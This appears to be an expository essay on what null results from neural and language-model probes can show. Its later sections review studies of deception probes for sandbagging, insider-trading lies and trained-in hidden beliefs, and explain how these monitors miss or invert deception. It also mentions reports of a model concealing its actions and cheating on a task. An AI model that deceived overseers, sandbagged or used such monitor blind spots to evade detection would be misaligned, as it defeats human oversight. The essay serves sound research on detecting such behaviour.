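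Category probes can also miss information that neurons carry. Recordings from patients with epilepsy had shown that neurons in the right amygdala, a small structure near the hippocampus, respond more strongly to pictures of animals than to pictures from other categories. When Dubois scanned other volunteers viewing pictures from several categories, a classifier could identify the category almost perfectly from visual areas but not from the amygdala. The scans were clearly good enough to reveal categories in some areas, but they did not do so in a region where single neurons distinguish animals from other things.

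## Shared and item-specific codes in language models

Researchers can read every number in a language model's activations exactly, so blurred measurement, such as averaging within a voxel, cannot explain a null result. They may still collect too little data or look at the wrong layer. They can also remove one part of an activation and test what remains.

### Splitting a word's activation into parts

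Houghton and colleagues studied 78 English word forms, such as "walk", that occur as both nouns and verbs. They ran six language models on ordinary sentences and averaged the activations for each word in each class, so that "walk" as a noun had one average and "walk" as a verb had another. They then split each average into four terms:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the average over all words and both classes. The item effect α(i) is how word i differs from that average in both classes, and the class effect β(c) is what all nouns or all verbs share. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever remains, such as how "walk" changes between noun and verb beyond the change common to all the words.

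An average over a few sentences contains noise, which could be mistaken for an interaction. The researchers therefore split each word's sentences into two halves, calculated the terms for each half, and measured each term's size as the dot product of its two estimates. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the result. They repeated the analysis with 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The terms made up the following shares of the variation among the averages at the final layer.

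| Term | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item effect | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class effect | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The item effect was much larger than the class effect, and less than 1 percent of the item effect lay along the class direction. A noun-or-verb probe that used only the class direction would capture almost no information about which word it was classifying, regardless of its score.

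### What remains after removing the shared direction

The researchers then tested whether the interaction contained information about word class, using the largest Pythia model and the largest OPT-BabyLM model. The OPT-BabyLM models are trained on text that resembles what children encounter. The researchers calculated the difference between the average noun activation and the average verb activation across all words, and removed that direction from every activation. They then trained a separate logistic probe for each word, for example to distinguish "walk" as a noun from "walk" as a verb. The item effect could not help these probes, because it is the same for every occurrence of a word.

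The noun-or-verb probes averaged 94 percent correct on Pythia and 90 percent on OPT-BabyLM. For subjects and objects, the scores were 84 and 80 percent. With shuffled labels, all four scores were between 50 and 52 percent.

A category-level probe would have missed this information. With two classes, a word's interaction as a noun is the negative of its interaction as a verb, and the interactions of all the nouns add up to zero. For example, after the removal, "walk" might be at +1 on some axis as a noun and −1 as a verb, while "talk" is at −1 as a noun and +1 as a verb. A probe trained on either word alone could separate its two uses perfectly, but the average noun and the average verb are both at 0. The equal-means theorem then implies that a linear probe trained on all the words together could do no better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to calculate the averages.

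The researchers created this situation by removing the shared direction. The intact models had a shared code for nouns and verbs, which an ordinary category probe could have detected. The experiment shows that much of the information about word class is also present in a form specific to each word, but it does not provide an example of a model that lacks a shared code to begin with.

The scores may also partly reflect neighbouring words. Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to", and traces of these words remain in the activation. Houghton and colleagues tried to predict the interaction from the preceding word's activation, which accounted for only 8 to 21 percent of it at the final layer. But they used averages, whereas the probes classified single occurrences, where the surrounding context accounted for 56 to 72 percent of the variation.

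Some word-specific structure seems to come from the networks themselves. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which an item and its class contributed independently to the next word. Those with a nonlinear layer still developed a small interaction between the two, which was reliably above zero in 45 percent of runs, against 5 percent expected by chance.

A code of this kind could arise if activations have the form described in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026). The paper models an activation as a sum of bindings, each written f ⊗ r, where f is a vector for a word and r is a vector for its role. A binding is a table of the products of each number in f with each number in r. If a model stored the noun "walk" as f(walk) ⊗ r(noun), the average over all nouns would be the average word vector bound to r(noun). If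 the average word vector were zero, nouns and verbs would have the same average activation, and a pooled linear probe would fail. The noun and verb uses of "walk" would still differ by f(walk) ⊗ (r(noun) − r(verb)), which a linear probe trained on that word alone could detect.

Zhang and McCoy fitted bindings to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and explained over 60 percent of the variance in three large language models. The roles were subject, verb and object, so the fit is only indirect evidence about nouns and verbs. Houghton and colleagues found a class effect, so the average word vector in their models could not have been exactly zero.

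### Known nouns and new nouns

A model can also learn facts about individual items without showing any sign of a general rule. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested this with an idea from research on children. Children learn that balls are round, and also that things with the same name usually have the same shape, which helps them with new names.

Cacioli trained small language models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Each of 32 invented nouns always appeared with the same shape word, out of ten possible, while the colour and texture words varied. On trained nouns, the models always chose the correct shape word over a wrong one. On eight new nouns, they chose the designated shape word 51 to 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

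A ten-way linear probe on the largest models identified the shape that went with a trained noun 99.2 percent of the time. As a control, Cacioli shuffled the shape labels 100 times and retrained the probe, which then scored 11.5 percent. Cacioli concluded that the activations encoded the link between noun and shape, not just the noun's identity.

That conclusion depends on how the shuffling worked. The probe's data were 80 test sentences about at most 32 nouns. If the shuffle gave each sentence its own random label, two sentences about a blicket could have had different labels, and even a probe that recognised every noun would have failed. To rule out recognition of nouns, the control would have to give each noun the same random shape in all its sentences, as Hewitt and Liang did with their random word labels. Each noun would also have to appear in both the training and test data, in different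 sentences. Either way, the 99.2 percent is strong evidence of information about individual items.

The score on new nouns is much weaker evidence that the models lacked the general rule. It came from the models' own choices, not from a probe, but a new noun's shape was arbitrary and nothing in the test sentence indicated it. Even a learner that knew that nouns go with shapes would have had to guess. Cacioli showed statistically that the scores were within 10 percentage points of chance, but a perfect learner would have scored in that range too.

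In a follow-up test, Cacioli put one example sentence about a new noun before the question, and the correct shape word's average rank among the ten improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had therefore not linked the shape to the noun in the example.

But the models could hardly have done so, because they barely distinguished one new noun from another. The activations for new nouns had an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. When Cacioli gave the new nouns input vectors borrowed from trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735. Their original input vectors had never been trained, which could explain the failure whether or not the models had learned something general about shape.

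### Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

Researchers also look for categories in language models without choosing labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation X from a short list of ingredients:

f = ReLU(W₁X + b₁)

X̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than numbers in X. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation X̂ and the use of many latents at once. A typical loss is ‖X − X̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ, where a larger λ penalises the use of latents more heavily. Researchers then examine which words activate a latent and give it a label such as "starts with S". The labelled latent acts as a category detector, and a value of zero is a null result.

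*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first described a systematic way in which these detectors fail. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, a general latent was active on most words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short". A linear probe on the same activations classified "short" correctly, and the model could name its first letter, so the activation did contain the first-letter information.

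A latent specific to the word "short" carried the information instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as closely as the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter much more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

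Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption and traced it to the penalty on latents. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s marks words that start with S, w marks the word "short", and the two are perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction must activate both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent along s + w can rebuild the same activation at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Using this latent and keeping the general latent for s at zero therefore reduces the penalty while rebuilding the activation equally well.

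The researchers confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only with a more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

To measure absorption in real models, they looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly even though no latent for the right letter was active. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent was aligned with the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases in which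 several latents share the absorbed information or the general latent is only weakened.

Later measurements suggest that an autoencoder's design affects how much absorption occurs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested over 200 autoencoders of seven types and extended the measure to partial absorption. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this as a general latent firing more weakly than usual when a specific latent is also active. The "Matryoshka" type, which must rebuild the activation from small sets of latents as well as the full set, had the least absorption.

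*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average absorption scores of 36.3 and 33.1 for autoencoders at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and 28.6 and 25.0 for transcoders, a related type of network. Lower scores are better, but the spread around each average was 13 to 20 points, so the transcoders' advantage is uncertain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin checked several measures used in this field and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them to judge autoencoders. Chanin left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure overall quality.

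The reverse can also happen, with a general latent replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this saves on the penalty. Suppose k related items, such as apple and pear, are present in one activation. Each item contributes a shared "fruit" direction plus a perpendicular part of length r that is specific to that item. If each latent costs λ, using k specific latents costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the "fruit" latent costs λ but leaves an error of kr². The general latent is cheaper when

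λ > r²k / (k − 1)

For r² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 with two items present and about 0.67 with four. With only one item present, the specific latent always gives a lower loss, because both options use one latent and only the general latent leaves an error. The calculation therefore applies to activations that mix several related items.

Trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 simulated settings. In a small Pythia model, the latents' directions also followed the predicted ordering across new word families. However, Zhang and colleagues developed that test after finding that their preregistered measure depended mainly on family size.

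Some latents become inactive for reasons other than absorption. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Although the noun still named the same kind of object, typically 20 to 60 percent of the original latents became inactive, and each added adjective increased that share. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka autoencoders should have lost noticeably fewer latents, but their losses were similar to those of the other autoencoders.

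In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. The model had therefore computed the corresponding information, even though these latents were inactive at the layer the researchers checked. A latent's inactivity at one layer is poor evidence that the model has stopped representing the shovel.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

In Othello, black and white take turns placing pieces. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. Li and colleagues (2022) trained probes to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but Chanin and colleagues note that nonlinear probes recovered the board. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

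Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" (the pieces of the player about to move) and "theirs" (the opponent's pieces). Linear probes then worked almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by shifting activations along the directions they had found.

The averages explain the difference. Suppose a square adds +v to the activation when it holds one of the mover's pieces and −v when it holds one of the opponent's. The averages for "mine" and "theirs" are then v and −v, which a linear probe can easily separate. A black piece is "mine" when black is about to move and "theirs" when white is, and each happens about half the time. The averages for black and white pieces are therefore both about ½v − ½v = 0.

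"Mine" and "theirs" are not exactly equally common. Players gain pieces on their own turns, so a piece of either colour is slightly more likely to belong to the player who has just moved. If the split is 48 percent "mine" and 52 percent "theirs", the average becomes −0.04v. But this shift affects both colours, so their averages remain nearly equal and a linear probe still has little information for distinguishing black from white. It can identify empty squares, which keeps its overall score above chance.

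A nonlinear probe can recover the colours by combining ownership with whose turn it is. Let ownership be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let turn be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Black pieces are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points form the diamond from the earlier example, rotated by 45 degrees. No line separates the colours, but multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for black and −1 for white.

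A linear probe could also recover the colours if it were used only on positions where black was about to move, because every black piece would then be "mine". Pooling positions from both players' turns hid the colour code, much as pooling words would hide the word-specific noun and verb codes that Houghton and colleagues found.

### Categories without human-like typicality

Other researchers found the opposite pattern, in which a model's categories matched people's but the arrangement of items within them did not. People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic typicality ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories.

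They first grouped the items automatically by the similarity of their activations and compared the groups with the human categories. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input word vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a fairly small model from 2018, reached 0.60.

For typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then compared the ranking of items by similarity with the human ranking. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, although one BERT model reached 0.38. The layers that best separated categories did even worse on typicality than the input vectors.

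Item-specific information can be complete even when the typicality correlation is zero. At the input, each word or piece of a word has its own vector, so "robin" and "penguin" are perfectly distinguishable no matter how typical they are. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress concepts and lose fine distinctions that people keep, but the low correlations do not establish this loss.

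The method could also miss typicality itself. Cosine similarity depends on every direction in the activation, including directions that reflect how common a word is or what contexts it appears in. If typicality lay along one direction among thousands, differences along the others could easily hide it. Researchers could look for such a direction by training a probe on the human ratings of some items and testing it on others. Shani and colleagues' comparison did not include this training, so their result concerns only one measure of similarity.

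Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different measure. They represented each word by the set of autoencoder latents it activated. They defined the similarity of two words as the number of latents activated by both, divided by the number activated by at least one of them. If "robin" activated 50 latents and "bird" activated 60, with 20 in common, their similarity would be 20/90, or 0.22.

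The new measure did not match human judgement better, even though people can often interpret individual latents. Its correlation with human typicality was close to zero in most categories, and its best agreement with human categories was lower than that of the models' input vectors. Similarity based on latents followed the models' own cosine similarities more closely than it followed human ratings.

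This second failure makes it less likely that Shani and colleagues' result was an artifact of cosine similarity, but the new measure has a similar weakness. It weights every latent equally and ignores how active each one is. If "robin" and "penguin" activated the same "bird" latent at different strengths, the measure would miss that difference.

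## What broad probes for deception or emotion leave open

Some probes for language models target general properties, such as whether a model is being deceptive, whether it treats a statement as true, or which emotion is influencing its reply. Each property is a category, and its items are particular kinds of lie, belief or feeling. For example, a model might lie as part of a role-play, lie to hide an insider trade, or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). Developers would like one deception probe for all of these, because they can't list in advance every way a model might deceive.

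### What a probe gains and loses from varied training

Suppose that one direction in a model's activations is a shared code for deception, and a second direction separates role-play lies from sandbagging. With invented numbers, honest replies average (0, 0) along these two directions, role-play lies average (1, 2), and sandbagging averages (1, −2). The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

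A linear probe trained only on role-play will have weights proportional to (1, 2). The average role-play lie then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the average honest reply scores 0. But the average sandbagging reply scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe ranks it as more honest than an honest reply. If the training data contain equal numbers of role-play lies and sandbagging replies, their differences along the second direction cancel out and the weights become proportional to (1, 0). Both kinds then score 1 on average, so the probe generalises across them, but it ignores the second direction, where both differ more from honest replies.

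Lies of omission might differ from honest replies by (0, 2). The broad probe would then give both an average score of 0, although they are easy to distinguish along the second direction.

Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of deceptive replies that a probe flags against the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUROC is the AUC described earlier, here the probability that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one. If two deceptive replies score 3 and 1 and two honest replies score 2 and 0, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. The AUROCs in the invented example are as follows.

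| Kind of lie | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on role-play and sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Sandbagging | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Omission | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The broad probe's score of 0.50 correctly indicates that omissions lack the shared code, but treating that score as a test for deception would give a false negative.

### Reversed scores hidden in an average

A test from August 2026 found reversals like this in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three sets of replies that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had collected from a larger model. The sets covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Each probe was trained on one set and tested on all three.

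On held-out replies from the set a probe was trained on, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on the other sets, the mean was 0.468. Five of those tests were far below chance, although the overall mean looks like a null result. These were the five probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, which scored 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. With standard errors of at most 0.016, the highest of these scores is about 14 standard errors below 0.5. The five average 0.21, so the other 25 must have averaged about 0.52.

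Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.157 into 0.843. The role-play probes' scores therefore contained a lot of information about which sandbagging replies were deceptive, much like the memory items whose pattern flipped when attention moved away. But to use that information, a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to find out that the scores had to be reversed.

The information a probe detects does not have to be about deception itself. The role-play replies were free conversation, and the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging replies even in the smallest model, which suggests that they may have used a shortcut such as formatting.

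In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found similarly mixed results in four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The study used three datasets: factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, role-play, and data from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model's stated answer contradicts its apparent belief. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset. The 24 scores on other datasets averaged 0.52, but they ranged from 0.147 to 0.874.

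| Training → test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 | 0.33 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 | 0.58 |

The second mean makes the signal look weak because the role-play probe did well in the two smaller models but was clearly reversed in the largest.

Kumar checked whether the probes had failed because different datasets need different layers. Retraining them at the best layer for the new dataset did not improve the average in the two larger models. However, Kumar's averages for the original layers in this check (0.711 and 0.602) do not match the transfer scores, which average 0.575 and 0.418, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

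### General and specialised deception probes

Apollo Research's own results were much better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B as it processed the same simple factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic tests, including insider trading and sandbagging.

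The August test does not contradict these results, because it used different training data and much smaller models. The small models also processed replies that the larger model had written, so they may have had no lie of their own to represent.

It is less clear what probes trained on instructions detect. In 29 to 41 percent of Kumar's "deceptive" factual examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe separated these from honest examples as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively in the 4-billion-parameter model. It seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or an intention that follows from it, so a null result from such a probe is weak evidence about a model that lies without being told to.

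In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared general and specialised probes. They generated pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. Across ten datasets, the probe trained with Apollo's default instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

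The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. The researchers also made a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the best three of the 16 for eight kinds, compared with three by chance. Specialisation helped, but several probes gave very similar scores, so they may have detected much the same thing.

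The largest gain was on MASK questions about facts the model knew, where the default probe scored 0.374 and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of the ten datasets, and nine of these probes scored at least 0.993. The activations for those nine datasets contained information that separated honest from deceptive replies, although some of it may have concerned topic or format.

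More varied training data can help. When Kumar added training examples in four writing styles, the probe's average AUROC on four other styles rose from 0.92 to 0.98 in the largest model. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found no overall benefit from training Apollo's kind of probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. Across 31 models, the median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with the varied data and 0.84 without it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies that a probe flags and the share of honest replies that it does not flag.

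Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. These models mentioned the belief in their written reasoning and used it when choosing French word endings, but denied it when asked. On these models, the Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 when the researchers instructed the original models to lie. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 would normally count as a null result, but the median AUROC was still 0.75, down from 0.91.

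The difference could come from the strict threshold Cooney and colleagues used, which flagged only 1 percent of ordinary replies. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 puts the two groups' means 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1 percent of honest replies would catch only about 8.5 percent of deceptive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

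The choice of threshold also affected Apollo's results. Cooney and colleagues found that Apollo's released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. After they corrected this, the share of role-play lies detected fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The correction does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

In another of their experiments, the result depended heavily on the probe. They instructed a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, without training it to do so. The Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50. A probe trained on activations from the model's answer to the question "did you lie?" reached 0.85 on the same behaviour.

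A deception probe may also find nothing because the model does not believe it is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

If a deception probe does no better than chance, and the choice of threshold doesn't explain the score, a researcher can conclude only that the replies do not differ from honest ones in the way this probe learned to detect. The model may still be deceiving someone in a way the probe does not detect.

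### Truth and negation

A similar problem had already appeared in truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes earlier researchers had trained on true and false statements misclassified simple negations of those statements. Some researchers took such failures to mean that language models have several separate notions of truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the negation failures with a two-dimensional code. In a simplified version, the first number in the activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second number equals the first for affirmative statements and has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements weights both numbers equally, so they cancel to 0 for every negated statement. A probe trained on both forms relies on the first number and classifies both correctly.

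*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) extended this argument to other kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each one, so there was a general direction that the probes trained on one kind had not found.

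Their experiments also produced a reversed score. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers labeled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the other kinds of truth. This makes sense if the probe had learned to detect literal truth, because the dataset's labels reversed literal truth and falsehood.

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights a with the weights b of a probe trained on the new data:

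similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This correlation accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. So a transfer score near 0.5 usually means that the two probes' scores are nearly uncorrelated, but a third direction could still work for both kinds of data.

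The researchers then looked for directions that work for only one kind of truth. They trained a probe on all the kinds, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They did the same for groups of related kinds. Finally, they trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes were still highly accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the others. So the activations held both general and specific information, and a broad probe would mainly use the general part.

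Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the poor transfer to sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share much of their mechanism. In twelve models, the attention heads (components that move information between words) most important for each overlapped by 40 to 87 percent. The paper attributes the poor transfer to overfitting, in which each trained probe picks up features specific to its own task as well as the shared signal. It recommends using the difference between average activations instead. In the invented example, though, that difference would also include the part specific to each kind of lie, so this method works only if the tasks are otherwise closely matched. The paper used identical templates for both tasks.

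A truth probe can also fail because the model hasn't learned whether a statement is true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) give the example of the false statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. Researchers can label it false, but the model may never have learned where Bissau is, and a two-way probe must still classify the statement as true or false. In tests on 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal for statements that were neither true nor false, distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood. If a test set contains many facts the model hasn't learned, a two-way probe could score near chance even if the model clearly distinguishes true from false statements about the facts it has learned.

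When a truth probe scores at chance in a new domain, the direction it learned does not separate true from false statements there. The model may still represent truth there, along either a different direction or a general one that the probe could not learn from its training data.

### The 171 emotion vectors

Researchers can build a separate probe for each emotion, so emotion probes might seem to leave less out. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built 171 of them for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a list of words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

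They recorded the activations at every layer, starting from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) of each story, and averaged each layer's activations over the story. Most of their reported results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion. If mₑ is this average for emotion e and m̄ is the average over all 171 emotions, the first version of the emotion vector is

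vₑ = mₑ − m̄

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore removed from every vector the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text, enough to cover half of the variance. The dot product of an activation and an emotion vector gives a score for that emotion.

The vectors' scores depended on more than emotional words. One test changed only the number of milligrams of a painkiller that the user mentioned taking, and the scores changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity made the model more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely.

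Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably reflect some peculiarities of the stories. They also found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, not the lasting emotional state of a character or of the assistant. A low score at one word therefore does not rule out influence from an emotion that registered earlier, because the model can draw on its activations at previous words. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

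The method could also give a null result when item-specific information is present, for two reasons. Averaging 1,200 stories removes most of what distinguishes one case of sadness from another, such as grief for a parent from grief for a dog. The 171 vectors also span at most 170 dimensions, because they initially add up to zero. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, such as Llama-3.3-70B, an activation could change in more than 8,000 independent directions without affecting any of the emotion scores.

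The emotion probes cannot detect anything at right angles to all 171 of their directions. Peiris (2026) makes this point in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, a critique of how Anthropic used the method on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Peiris suggests that the model may represent features of its situation instead of emotions, such as how many options remain or whether someone is monitoring it. These features would partly match emotion vectors because people describe such situations in emotional language. If the model found a way to cheat on a task, its "desperation" score could then fall because it was no longer stuck, without any emotion having driven the cheating.

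The number of invisible directions does not measure how much information the probes miss. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and Ying and colleagues estimated that their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. As Peiris acknowledges, the emotion vectors could capture a large or small share of the variation.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the vectors represent emotions or just the words that go with them. The paper repeated the story method using averaged word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. These vectors also identified emotions in stories on new topics, even when the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. For example, a story about a desperate man might mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who left him, and words for these events are common near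 "desperate". Vectors built from the stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher in AUROC than vectors for the emotion words alone. The test did not use Claude's original stories, and it does not explain the effects of adding emotion vectors to the model's activations. But if the probes depend partly on typical vocabulary, they could miss an emotion in an unusual setting.

Peiris proposes a test of whether the emotion probes miss something important. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes episodes in which the model hid what it had done. The researchers examined these episodes with sparse autoencoder latents and a tool that describes activations in words, but the report gives no emotion scores for the episodes. If the emotion scores stayed flat while latents for concealment were active, the probes would have missed activity relevant to the model's behaviour.

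The report compares one latent, for unsafe and risky code, with the emotion vectors. The latent's cosine similarity with the nearest emotion vectors was about 0.13, so any single emotion vector accounts for less than 2 percent of its squared length. All 171 together could account for much more. The report gives no such comparison for the concealment latents.

Flat emotion scores during those episodes would show only that the activations had changed little along the 171 directions at the words and layer tested. The model could still have been in a non-neutral state, and a feeling outside the list could have played a part.

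## How much a null result counts as evidence of absence

A flat emotion score, a deception probe at chance or a memory signal at baseline shows that the information is absent only if four premises hold. Each kind of failure described so far makes one of them false.

| Premise | Ways it can be false |
|---|---|
| If the information were present, it would take a form that this probe can read. | The items have unrelated codes, the categories have the same average activation, or the code changes when attention shifts. |
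| It would be in the activations that the researcher sampled. | The brain holds the item in another region or in the connections between neurons, or the model represents it at another layer or word. |
| It would be strong enough to detect. | The study has too few people or trials, or only some of the items carry the code. |
| The probe found nothing. | The scores are reliably below baseline, or opposite results cancel out in an average. |

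If all four premises hold, the information is probably absent. It is not certain, because even a powerful test sometimes misses a real signal.

The greatest weakness of category-level probes is their form, since a probe that merges two representations cannot show that the model fails to separate them, as Mahran proved. For example, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on seven open language models to sort texts into 28 emotions, and into seven or four broader groups. The paper acknowledges that these probes do not directly test distinctions within a group, such as fear versus nervousness. Even a low score on all 28 emotions would not show that this distinction is absent, because a probe can do badly on average and still separate that pair. The paper suggests training probes on single pairs or within one group.

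### How a null result changes the odds

The odds of presence are the probability that the information is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a null result on these odds:

odds after = odds before × P(null | present) / P(null | absent)

If the information is present, the test misses it with probability 1 − power. If it is absent, the test correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − false-positive rate. A null result therefore multiplies the odds of presence by

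(1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

LaRocque and colleagues calculated the power of their item-level test for unattended directions of motion at several signal strengths. The results below are for repeat trials, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

| Strength of the unattended signal, relative to the attended one | Power | Odds for absence, starting from even odds | Probability of absence |
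|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.9% | 18.6 to 1 | 95% |
| Half | 75.8% | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| A quarter | 32.2% | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

For a half-strength signal, the multiplier is 0.242/0.95, or about 0.25. The same null result is good evidence against a full-strength signal but hardly any evidence against a faint one. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour of a half-strength signal would still favour it by 2.3 to 1 after the null result.

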